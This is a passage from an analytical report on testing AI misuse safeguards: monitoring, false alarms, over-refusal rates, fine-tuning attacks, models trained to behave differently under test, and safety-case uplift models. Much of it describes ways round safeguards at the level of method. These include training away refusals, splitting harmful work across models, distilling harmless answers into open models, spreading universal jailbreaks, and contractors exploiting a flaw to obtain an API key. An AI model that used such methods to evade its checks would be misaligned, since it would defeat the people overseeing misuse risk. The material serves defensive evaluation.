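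Detections are also hard to interpret without knowing how many cases the developer missed. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found them through automated safeguards and human investigations. A rise in the number of banned accounts could mean more misuse or better detection. The overlap between the accounts that each route found would allow a capture–recapture estimate of how many were missed, but the estimate would probably be too low because both routes are likely to catch careless attackers first.

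Logs are better evidence when they show an attacker trying and settling for a weaker model. One researcher spent weeks planning work on adapting bird flu to mammals and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, all of them with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic attributes this choice of models to the classifiers on its stronger ones and estimates that the researcher got mostly clerical help. The researcher might have had other reasons, such as price, but the case is still better evidence about the classifiers than an empty log would be.

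A developer can also measure $q$ directly by having a red team run realistic campaigns without telling the reviewers, then counting how many the reviewers catch. Even a crude version of this test might have exposed the fault on Anthropic's feedback platforms. Anthropic's own teams and red-teamers had produced more than 1,100 of the transcripts that the later search flagged. Some of these people may have expected the classifiers to be off, but the fault would probably not have lasted 11 months if someone had routinely checked that test attacks reached the log.

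A second incident on those platforms shows that a developer can respond quickly to misuse it did not detect itself. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

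### False alarms and changes after release

Monitoring has to find a few attackers among a large number of honest users. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, ten of which are malicious, and its classifier catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. Reviewers would face about 10,000 false alarms a day and nine or ten correct ones. If the developer banned every flagged account, nearly everyone it banned would be innocent. This is a good reason to require several signals before a ban, even though waiting for them lowers $d$.

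Extra layers also create extra false alarms. If three layers each block 2% of harmless requests and their mistakes are independent, honest users lose about 5.9% of their requests. If the layers make the same mistakes, users lose only 2%. The independence that helps layers catch attackers therefore also makes them block more harmless requests. McKenzie and colleagues let their test system refuse 15% of harmless requests, and describe that rate as impractically high for most applications.

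Anthropic intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, which let it offer the model to people in other fields but made it much less useful to biologists. Claude Opus 5.5 has similar safeguards to Fable 5.1. It answered only 37.3% of BioTIER's benign and borderline questions on October 29, 2026, and 56.7% a week later, while its refusal rate on hazardous questions stayed near 99%, according to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026).

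That looks like a clear improvement, but BioTIER uses direct questions, so its results can't show whether the looser classifier is also easier to jailbreak. To find out, somebody would have to repeat the red teaming on the changed system.

Refusal rates can also fall after release. Between early October and early November, Grok 4.7's refusal rate on hazardous questions fell from 88.5% to about 80%. On a set of 398 prompts, that means roughly 80 weren't refused, up from 46. In an earlier comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate had risen from 46% to 74%, and almost all of its refusals had become blocks by the API instead of replies from the model. SecureBio takes this as a sign of a new or stricter classifier. The higher rate doesn't show what Gemini would do if that classifier failed, a problem SecureBio also found with Astra.

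Most of the other models SecureBio tracks were stable over the month, but a bounded claim that covers three months still can't rest on refusal rates from launch day alone.

Blocking too much can weaken monitoring as well. The chikungunya platform's developer routed requests to other models because academic customers disliked Claude's refusals. Some of the research on the platform was probably harmless, but once requests went to other models, Anthropic could no longer block the dangerous ones or learn from them.

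## Fine-tuning access and reuse of outputs

Red teams usually attack the model as the developer trained it. A fine-tuning service lets customers train that model further, so they may be using a model that no red team has tested.

### What the customer changes

In the most common kind of fine-tuning service, the customer uploads a file of example prompts and desired answers, and chooses a few settings, such as how many times training goes through the file. Classifiers first screen the file, and the provider rejects it if they flag too much of it, according to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025). The provider then trains the model, and the customer uses the result through the API. Google Cloud describes a cheaper method, adapter tuning, which changes only a small subset of the model's parameters. Because the provider hosts the tuned model, it can still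 run its other safeguards.

A small change to a model's parameters can greatly change its behaviour, including whether it refuses requests. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, pointed out that existing safeguards restricted what a finished model would say but did not cover what customers might train it to do. They also found that training on harmless data weakened refusals, though less than training on harmful data did. A company that tunes a model on its own customer service records may therefore unintentionally make it less safe, and the developer's tests of the original model wouldn't reveal the change.

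Screening the training file isn't enough to protect a hosted model's safeguards. Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) showed in *Covert Malicious Finetuning* that a customer could remove them with training data that passed inspection. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) found in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* that checking examples one by one has limits that a better classifier cannot remove, although they don't think their attack is the most practical one.

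### Evidence for a model that customers can train

The bounded claim is about an access configuration, which here is the whole tuning service, and the training file is one of the things the attacker can choose. The developer therefore doesn't need to red-team every tuned model for 1,000 hours, which would be impossible. It can give a red team the budget $B$, let it submit as many training jobs as the budget allows, and count how often it gets the listed help from any of the resulting models.

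The developer can also run an automatic evaluation of each tuned model before the customer may use it. Microsoft did this when it offered fine-tuning of GPT-4, and it also screened the training data. The screening looked for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, which are not the harms at issue in a claim about weapons or cyberattacks. According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation, a customer whose data fails the screening gets a message naming the categories and is not charged for the failed job. This is fair to a customer who made an honest mistake, but it also gives an attacker free attempts with feedback, at least until someone bans the account.

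This kind of evaluation is good at catching accidental damage. If a tuned model refuses all 300 harmful prompts in a test, its failure rate on similar prompts is probably below 1%. That result is much weaker evidence if the customer wanted the model to pass, because training can make a model behave one way on tests and quite differently elsewhere, as Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models show.

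Separate classifiers on requests and answers are more reliable than the model's refusals because the customer cannot train them. Still, the developer measured their miss rate on the original model's answers, and a fine-tuned model may write differently. Probes have a bigger problem because they read the model's activations, which fine-tuning changes. The developer should measure both again on models that a red team has fine-tuned. It should also assume that an attacker has already trained away the refusals, which leaves the classifiers as the only layer that blocks answers in real time.

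Restricting who can fine-tune which models reduces the number of attackers and makes each new account harder to get. The simplest restriction is not to offer fine-tuning for the most dangerous models. The developer's claim about those models then doesn't have to cover fine-tuning.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

The most detailed public example of worst-case fine-tuning concerns gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. Anyone can retrain published weights, so OpenAI needed an inability argument that would still hold after retraining. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker who is technically skilled, can collect specialist data and can spend perhaps several million dollars on computing, but could not build such a model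 from scratch. They trained the model with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which are probably better than most attackers'.

They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusal rate to nearly 0% and preserved its general abilities. They then trained it for particular harms. For biology, they added specialist data and trained it to use a web browser better. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises.

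The biology training raised many scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The fine-tuned model beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one internal benchmark, did worse than o3 on the others, and performed about equally in SecureBio's tests. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The cyber training raised scores on the hardest exercises only slightly, within the margin of error, and the model could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the larger model did not reach "High" capability in either area.

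Comparing the tuned model with o3 was sensible because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High threshold. It only had to determine whether the tuned model was clearly more capable than o3, not exactly where the threshold lay. However, any mistake in the judgement of o3 would carry over to the judgement of the tuned model.

Worst-case training brings the testers' best score closer to what users could achieve, but a gap remains. Wallace and colleagues say that their training sets were fairly small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools and did not try restoring the biology and chemistry documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking exercises. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that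 many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably couldn't.

OpenAI also found that, in biology, gpt-oss would add little to what other open models could already do. Wallace and colleagues did not give the other models comparable training, so the comparison understates what those models can do and, if anything, overstates what gpt-oss adds.

A developer would have to change this design for a hosted service. Its testers should work through the customer's interface, with the same training methods and settings, because an attacker couldn't use anything else. They could also test with internal access, as OpenAI did, to get a rough upper limit. If the original model is already above the threshold, as GPT-6 Astra is in cyber, they should mainly measure how much dangerous help gets past the classifiers once fine-tuning has removed the refusals.

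### Which models customers can tune

Customers apparently cannot tune the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google through the standard services. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide listed only three models, all from the older GPT-4.1 family, and OpenAI is closing its self-serve tuning platform. According to its *Deprecations* page, customers who had never tuned a model lost access on May 7, and those who had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2. From January 6, 2027, nobody will be able to start a new tuning job. The page gives no reason for the closure, so the closure isn't evidence that OpenAI considers tuning too dangerous. Existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, so a claim about OpenAI's API next year still has to cover them.

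Anthropic has offered very little fine-tuning access. As of July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024.

Google allows more. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on November 20. The entries that introduce the stronger Gemini 4 models list many features but not tuning. Since September, Google Cloud has also let customers try reinforcement learning through its web console, with a reward they define in code or with another model. Such a job may contain few example answers to filter, so the provider would also have to check what the customer is rewarding.

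Google also sells Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a version of the same model that it trained further for cybersecurity, and restricts it to approved customers. Presumably Google thinks the extra training makes an important difference. A customer with much less data may not be able to reproduce the effect, and OpenAI's poor results with cyber training suggest that doing so is hard. But Google's restriction is a good reason to run a worst-case test on the ordinary version and publish the result.

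Some controls protect the customer more than the public. Microsoft's Foundry platform lets ordinary users train a model but allows only owners to deploy it. This could stop a rogue employee, but not an attacker who is an owner.

### Harmless answers and a weaker model

An attacker can also do the dangerous part of the work outside the API. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested an attacker who has a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that doesn't. The attacker asks the capable model only for harmless help and uses the weaker model for the rest, so the capable model doesn't have to be jailbroken.

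One test had 300 tasks, each requiring a working program with a specific security flaw. Claude 3 Opus alone completed none of them, and Llama 2 70B, an open model, completed about 2%. Together they completed 43%. Llama 2 barely improved when it went through the same stages without Claude, which suggests that the gain came from Claude's contribution.

No other pair in the study gained as much. Mistral 7B went from 24% alone to 50% with Claude 3 Opus, while Mixtral 8x7B went only from 25% to 31%. Jones and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade the programs and did not have security specialists check them. Today's open models could probably do most of these tasks without help, so these results are weak evidence about current risk. The same division of labour might still work on tasks too hard for today's open models.

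### Training an open model on the answers

With this approach the attacker needs the API every time. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, studied a more lasting version. They collected about 5,000 harmless chemistry answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained open models on them, and tested the results on eight chemical weapons tasks. They report the share of the gap that the training closed,

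$$\text{PGR} = \frac{m(F)-m(W)}{m(S)-m(W)},$$

where $m$ is the score, $W$ is the open model before training, $F$ is the same model afterwards and $S$ is Claude 3.5 Sonnet without its safeguards. If the open model scores 1 and Claude scores 3, a score of 1.8 after training closes 40% of the gap.

Llama 3.3 70B closed 39% of the gap after training on the frontier model's answers. Training on a similar amount of chemistry textbook material, or on the open model's own answers, helped little or made performance worse. The frontier model's answers therefore contributed something the attacker could not easily have got from a textbook. Those answers totaled about 10 million tokens, which would cost around $150 at an assumed price of $15 per million.

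Kaunismaa and colleagues then tried the classifier-guarded system from Anthropic's public demonstration. It refused 99.92% of their original questions, which were harmless. They wrote about 13,500 new ones and used 4,035 of the answers to close 49% of the gap, about as much as with answers from an unguarded model. The system had resisted determined jailbreakers for days, but it gave almost no protection here, even though it refused far too many questions. To prevent this, Anthropic would have had to block many questions about everyday chemistry.

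The safeguards reduced the attacker's gain by about a third by denying access to harmful answers. Training on harmless answers closed 34% of the gap, compared with 51% for harmful ones. But harmless answers from Claude Opus 4, a newer model, closed 71% of the same gap, so using a better teacher model more than offset that reduction.

These percentages are not probabilities of making a weapon. The AI model that graded the answers agreed with human experts 88% of the time about which of two answers was better, but it caught only about half of the mistakes that the researchers had planted, and one wrong step can ruin a synthesis. The keyword-based method that Anthropic used in its first bounty caught about a tenth of them, so some of the answers counted as successful in that bounty may also have been useless. The percentage can also mislead when the open model is nearly as good as the hosted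 one, because a tiny improvement then closes much of the gap. A developer should report the scores themselves as well as the percentage.

### Whether the API supplied the capability

In both studies the hosted model produced only harmless answers, so strictly speaking nobody elicited a dangerous capability from it, and the results don't refute even the absolute claim. They probably don't refute the bounded claim either, since it covers help with listed tasks, and answering a harmless chemistry question is unlikely to be one of them. They clearly affect only the claim about expected harm, because the harm is the same wherever the attacker combines the answers.

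This reading is technically right, but a developer could then say truthfully that nobody can elicit weapons help through its API while the API makes attackers considerably more dangerous. The opposite reading is worse. If any contribution counted, a chemistry course would fail the test, and so would every useful model. A better solution is to add a claim about uplift. For an attacker $a$ and an access configuration $C$, it would be

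$$\Pr[a \text{ succeeds with } C]-\Pr[a \text{ succeeds without } C]\le\delta.$$

The attacker may use open models, search engines and textbooks in both cases. The limit $\delta$ must be above zero, and how far above depends on how bad the harm would be.

A developer can compare scores on test tasks, although it can't measure the chance of a real attack. In an invented example, people using the best open model and public sources complete 25 of 100 tasks. They complete 45 when they also have the safeguarded API, and 80 when they instead have a helpful-only version of the hosted model. The API adds 20 tasks despite its safeguards, and the safeguards prevent another 35. Ordinary red teaming would completely miss those 20 added tasks because it looks for harmful answers from the hosted model. Testers should try both using the API's answers directly and training an open model on them.

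The result would go out of date quickly, because any developer's new release could create a more dangerous combination. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend continuing such tests for as long as a model is available. Developers of open models could run them too, and Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that they allow for better frontier models in the future. The effect of a model that does not exist yet is hard to estimate, and developers cannot recall published weights if their estimate is wrong.

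The hosted model's developer also cannot take back answers the model has already given. Once an attacker has trained an open model on them, bans and patches on the API make no difference, so the developer has to notice while the attacker is still collecting answers. Detection is hard because the requests are harmless. Even if one in 1,000 led to a ban, an attacker asking 13,500 questions would lose only about 14 accounts. Training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, known as distillation, is also a normal commercial practice. Google Cloud announced early access to a distillation service for Gemini in May 2026.

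Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest checking customers' identities or reserving some scientific abilities for vetted users. Vetting looks more promising than a cap on requests, because on some of their tasks the open model stopped improving after about 500 examples, and an ordinary business customer could send that many requests in a day.

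## From the cost of an attack to a judgement of risk

AISI's experts needed more than seven hours to get help with biological misuse from one well-defended system. That alone doesn't show whether the system is safe to release, because a delay that might deter someone acting on impulse would hardly deter a person who expects to spend a year on a weapon. The developer has to compare the effort needed to get past the safeguards with the effort attackers are willing to make, then estimate how much harm the undeterred attackers would do.

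### AISI's five steps

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides this work into five steps. First, the developer states what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under which assumptions. A usage policy that forbids cyberattacks, for example, becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent them. Second, the developer lists the safeguards it plans to use. Some stop a person with access from getting harmful help, others keep attackers from getting access, and a third group keeps the rest working as new jailbreaks appear. Third, the developer gathers evidence, which outsiders either produce or check. Fourth, it plans how to test the safeguards again at regular intervals. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim, and ideally shows its reasoning to outside reviewers.

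The last step is the hardest, because someone has to decide how many hours the safeguards must resist attack. AISI later worked with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT on a complete example, which AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents as one of several possible paths.

### The claims, from C0 to C3

That example is *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues. It concerns an imaginary assistant that, without safeguards, could help novices cause large-scale harm. A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The other claims support the top claim, C0, which is that the assistant with its safeguards does not raise the expected harm from one class of risks above a set threshold.

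| Claim | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | The assistant can push this risk over the threshold only by helping novices along one known route | Experts' reading of capability tests |
| C2 | The risk from that route stays below the threshold while safeguards and company procedures are in force | C2.1 to C2.3 |
| C2.1 | The developer corrects the deployment within a month of seeing the risk climb towards the threshold | Written procedures |
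| C2.2 | Safeguard tests give a cautious estimate of the risk one month ahead | Red teaming, tests of bans, and a model of uplift |
| C2.3 | That estimate is below the threshold | The result of the calculation |
| C3 | The safeguards stay in place for as long as the assistant is available | Company commitments, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to remove them |

C1 is the claim that the assistant adds little to the danger from experts or any other route, which makes it an inability claim. OpenAI's case for GPT-6 Astra in biology has the same structure.

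Most of the difficulty is in C2.2, which Clymer and colleagues break down into further claims. The test requests must represent what novices would ask for, and the tested safeguards must be no stronger than the released ones. The red-teamers must be more competent than the average novice, have at least the same resources, and have good incentives. The model must behave in tests as it does with customers. For several of these claims, the only evidence is "expert assessment", so a reviewer would want to know who the experts were and what they disagreed about.

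C3 is weaker than it looks because the evidence for it covers only deliberate removal of the safeguards. Safeguards can also fail by accident, as when the classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms were off for 11 months.

### Turning red-team hours into a curve

To support C2.2, specialists write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the route to harm, and hide it from the team building the safeguards. Red-teamers work through the requests in any order, trying to get useful answers. They can search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, as a novice could. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the answer from a model without safeguards). Each red-teamer's results are plotted as a curve that relates the hours spent getting past safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

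Constant bans would make this test slow and noisy, so the developer measures the delay they cause separately. In the main test, it tells red-teamers when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty for each one. Another team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust that estimate for illegal methods the team can't use. If a red-teamer spends 10 hours on jailbreaks and would have lost three accounts, each taking 8 hours to replace, the adjusted time is 34 hours. Adding the times this way is reliable only if the methods that beat the filters don't also make bans less likely.

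The red team consists of contractors and bounty participants. Clymer and colleagues want the contractors to have a proven record of getting past safeguards and to own no shares in the developer, since a shareholder might prefer the release to go ahead. Contractors earn a bonus for raising the estimated risk, and the developer drops those who do much worse than their peers.

The developer then combines the individual curves and extends them to cover more requests than the red team fulfilled. It needs to preserve the variation between people, because an average can greatly understate the danger. If half of all novices find a jailbreak immediately and the other half need 60 weeks, the average is 30 weeks, even though half of the novices face no obstacle.

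### The uplift model

The curve shows the cost of an attack. To turn it into an estimate of harm, Clymer and colleagues compare the risk with the safeguarded assistant to the risk without the assistant:

$$U = R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}.$$

Each risk depends on how many attempts people make, how long they persist and how likely they are to succeed in that time:

$$R_{\text{none}} = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{none}}(t)\,f(t)\,dt, \qquad R_{\text{post}} = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\,f(t)\,dt.$$

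Here $a$ is the number of attempts per year and $D$ is the expected damage from a success. The function $f(t)$ is the distribution of attempts by time spent, and $p(t)$ is the chance that an attempt of length $t$ succeeds.

Nobody can observe $p_{\text{post}}$ directly, so the developer derives it from $p_{\text{pre}}$, the chance of success with an assistant that has no safeguards. If an attacker can use $Q$ answers a week, then $r$ answers take $r/Q$ weeks. Safeguards add $E(r)$ weeks, which is what the red team measured. The attacker ends up with the same chance of success, only later:

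$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

The published formula for $R_{\text{none}}$ contains $p_{\text{pre}}$, but by the paper's own definitions it should contain $p_{\text{none}}$. This must be a mistake, because the formula as printed would compare the safeguarded assistant with an unguarded one and make almost any safeguarded release appear to reduce risk.

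For an example with invented numbers, suppose novices make 20 attempts a year. An attempt has no chance of success until the attacker has 200 useful answers, and a 5% chance after that. Collecting the answers takes 10 weeks without safeguards and 40 weeks with them. If 30% of attempts last at least 10 weeks, the expected number of successes without safeguards is

$$20 \times 0.30 \times 0.05 = 0.30 \text{ a year}.$$

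If only 2% last 40 weeks, the number with safeguards is

$$20 \times 0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.02 \text{ a year}.$$

In this example, the safeguards reduce the risk from about one successful attack every three years to one every 50 years because most attackers give up, although a sufficiently patient attacker would still succeed.

To calculate the uplift, the developer also needs the risk without the assistant. Suppose the work would take 50 weeks without it and 1% of attempts last that long, which gives 0.01 successes a year. The safeguarded assistant adds 0.01 successes a year, and an unguarded one would add 0.29. With the misprinted formula, the safeguarded assistant would seem to prevent 0.28 successes a year.

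It would be hard for safeguards to add 30 weeks of work. At 40 hours a week, that is six hours for each of the 200 answers. Davies says the hardest systems take his team around five hours to jailbreak, so a novice would have to spend longer on every answer than experts spend on a jailbreak. That could happen if each jailbreak stopped working almost immediately. If the novice could reuse one jailbreak for all 200 answers, five hours of extra work would leave the risk at almost 0.30.

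### When a jailbreak spreads

Attackers also don't have to find the jailbreak themselves. If somebody posts a universal jailbreak that novices can use, $E(r)$ falls to almost zero for everyone who sees it. In the example, the expected number of successes eventually returns to 0.30 a year, 15 times the previous level, although no attacker has become more skilled. It therefore isn't enough for red-teamers to be better than the average novice, because the most skilled person to publish a method can determine $E(r)$ for everyone else.

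But the increase takes time. Someone who starts on the day of the leak needs 10 weeks to get 200 answers at 20 a week. If the developer blocks the jailbreak after four weeks, that person will have only 80. Someone who already had 120 answers before the leak could reach 200 in that time.

Clymer and colleagues simulate this process many times, with attackers starting on different dates and the safeguards failing suddenly. With their illustrative numbers, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold. They conclude that a one-month deadline is short enough.

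The developer follows three policies to meet that deadline. It doesn't release an assistant whose estimated risk is above the threshold. After release, red-teamers keep looking for weaknesses, sometimes for months, and watch for jailbreaks that other people publish or sell. If the forecast shows the risk passing the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

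A month can be enough time for a repair. Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 in about two weeks, with the model switched off. But the month in C2.1 starts when the developer identifies the problem. If attackers keep a jailbreak private for three months and the developer then takes another month to fix it, the attackers have had it for four months. The simulation also leaves out new attackers. If the leak attracts them, the threshold is crossed sooner.

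The right deadline depends on how quickly the harm can happen. The cyber safety case template by Goemans and colleagues allows seven days to deal with a new kind of AI-enabled attack: one to detect it, five to update the safety case and one to take the model offline. That would be too slow for an attack that an AI agent can finish in an afternoon. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a developer probably couldn't respond in time to harms that happen quickly, and leave them as an open problem.

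### Where the assumptions fail

The uplift model depends on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error would overstate the risk.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Nobody succeeds with less than two weeks' work | An agent does most of the work in a few days |
| The number of attempts is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year | People who would never have tried now think they could succeed |
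| Attempts are independent | Attackers share jailbreaks and results |
| The assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes | Its help also makes a successful attack more damaging |
| Novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, but more slowly | They skip whatever is hard to get and find it elsewhere |
| Novices want a fixed number of answers a day, and more would not help | They collect the answers in advance |

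A developer can allow for extra attempts by choosing a high value for $a$. If the assistant doubled the number of attempts in the example, the expected successes with safeguards would rise from 0.02 to 0.04. Extra attempts are plausible in cybersecurity. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports tentative estimates in which AI raised the total risk for seven of nine kinds of attack. The increase came from the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack, with no single factor dominating. A model in which AI only saves time would miss much of this increase unless the developer raised its other numbers too.

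The assumption that attackers would ask the model the same questions as red-teamers is harder to make conservative. An attacker who finds that one answer takes 20 hours to extract can look for it in a textbook or ask another company's model. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, an attacker refused by one model will probably try several. Red-teamers who must get every answer from one assistant would therefore overestimate the attacker's delay.

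The limit on useful answers per day matters just as much. In the safety case, the developer updates the safeguards every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. During tests, it also updates them after every three successful requests to stop a red-teamer from using one jailbreak on the whole list. Clymer and colleagues call this conservative because experts judge that a novice can't use more than three answers a day. If the experts are wrong, a real attacker could save all 200 answers before the next update, and the test would have greatly overstated the safeguards' strength. So the one-month rule also depends on attackers needing answers to questions that arise only as the work goes on.

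Harms that need few requests cause a similar problem. If safeguards add six hours per answer, they add 1,200 hours to a project that needs 200 answers, but only 12 hours to one that needs two. Twelve extra hours would not deter any plausible novice who is willing to plan a major attack. Clymer and colleagues also warn that a class of harm with many routes is difficult to represent in one set of requests. They suggest testing the routes that are easiest or look most like harmless work, and justifying the assumption that the others are at least as well protected.

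### Guessed numbers

The figure that matters most in the worked example is the 2% of attempts that last 40 weeks. If it were 10%, the expected successes with safeguards would be 0.10 a year, five times as many. People who would persist that long are rare and have good reasons not to answer surveys, so the developer has to rely on experts' guesses about them. It could deliberately guess high, but doubling each of the number of attempts, the share that persist, the chance of success and the damage would raise the estimated harm 16-fold. Clymer and colleagues worry that very cautious estimates would raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

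Other attempts to calculate expected harm have run into the same shortage of data. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the number of attacks by the chance of success, the harm per success, and a factor for how the developer releases the model. This factor is 1 for public API access, less than 1 for restricted access, and can be more than 1 for published weights. This makes it easy to compare kinds of release, but the factors are the researchers' illustrative guesses. A red team's time curve would be better evidence of what a particular API's safeguards contribute.

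Even the baseline is uncertain. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion in damage a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biology, they judge the evidence too thin to support any numerical threshold. Clymer and colleagues write their formulas in terms of attempts to synthesise a pathogen, so the safety case depends on estimates for biology, where fewer are available.

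### Measuring uplift in people

Some of these numbers can come from experiments. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that red-teaming exercises usually stop when harmful content appears. Few of them measure what the same person could have achieved with a search engine. They recommend testing people without AI, AI without people, and people with AI, and reporting the ratio

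$$U_{\text{ratio}}=\frac{\text{performance with AI}}{\text{performance without AI}}.$$

Testing the model alone shows whether the participants are using it well. If the model does better alone than participants do with its help, people may get more out of it once they learn to use it.

The ratio is easy to compare between studies, but the uplift model requires the difference between two risks. A ratio of 5 could describe an increase from 0.01% to 0.05% or from 10% to 50%. The ratio is infinite if nobody succeeds without AI, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the AI has given people a completely new ability. In a small study, however, an infinite ratio may only be due to chance. If novices have a 10% probability of success without AI, a control group of eight will contain no successes 43% of the time.

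Many past studies have been roughly that small, and their results vary. Vaccaro and colleagues list two Anthropic studies in which people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One found a ratio of 2.1, and the other found 1.5, which was not statistically significant.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work on tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use leading AI models with the safety classifiers off, and the others had only the ordinary internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

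These results don't show that AI was useless, because with so few successes they are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. By the usual formula for a one-sided test, a trial with this baseline needs about 45 people per group for a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold increase, but about 440 to detect a doubling. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect a study should be able to detect. That seems too lenient here, because doubling the chance of success doubles the expected harm. They are right that a developer should test whether any effect is small enough to tolerate, rather than rely on the absence of a significant difference.

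Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. If an attempt has a 5% chance of success without AI, this range corresponds to a chance of 3.7% to 13.1% with AI. People with AI also got further through the procedures and grew cells successfully about six days earlier, so part of AI's effect was to save time, as the uplift model assumes.

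Experiments using computer-based tasks have found much more uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it across eight sets of biology tasks. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

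A developer who used 4.16 in the uplift model would get a very different answer from one who used 1.4. The laboratory result of 1.4 is closer to what the model needs, since an attacker has to make something work physically, but it may now be too low. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, examined the participants' conversations and found that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice. The 2026 models gave more accurate advice, so at least part of the obstacle was the quality of the advice and not the participants' lack of practical skill.

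Large trials take months, and a new model may be released before the results are ready. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores and saving human trials for spot checks. The gap between the computer and laboratory results is a reason for caution. The predictions would have to be based on trials that resemble the real task, and the most realistic trials would be unethical. For substitute tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues propose a minimum correlation of 0.25 with the task of concern, which is a low bar because it leaves about 94% of the variation unexplained.

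### Confidence in the whole argument

Suppose every claim in the safety case seems likely to be true. The conclusion can still be doubtful, because it needs all of them. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worked this out for the seven-day deadline in the cyber template. Their fragment of the argument has seven components, including the claims about detection, updating and shutdown and the reasons for thinking that the evidence is relevant. If the doubt about component $i$ is $d_i$, then

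$$\Pr[\text{all true}] \ge 1-\sum_i d_i.$$

To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, the developer must be about 99.3% confident in each component. Multiplying the probabilities, which requires the components to be independent, gives almost the same answer. Barrett and colleagues also list independence as an assumption of the sum, but the inequality holds even if the doubts are not independent.

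The misuse safety case has 11 claims at the bottom of its tree. If a developer were 95% confident in each and they were independent, it would be only 57% confident that all were true. To reach 95% overall, it would need to be about 99.5% confident in each. It is hard to imagine anyone being that sure that a set of requests represents what novices will ask, or that experts have correctly guessed how long attackers will keep trying.

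This doesn't mean there is a 43% chance of disaster, because a claim can be slightly wrong without pushing the risk over the threshold, especially if the other estimates are cautious. The calculation also makes a more thorough argument look weaker, since splitting one vague claim into three precise ones creates three chances to be wrong instead of one. Barrett and colleagues suggest supporting important claims with separate lines of evidence, so that one mistake doesn't invalidate the conclusion. They also note that a developer can be more confident in a more modest claim, for example that harm above a certain size has at most a stated probability.

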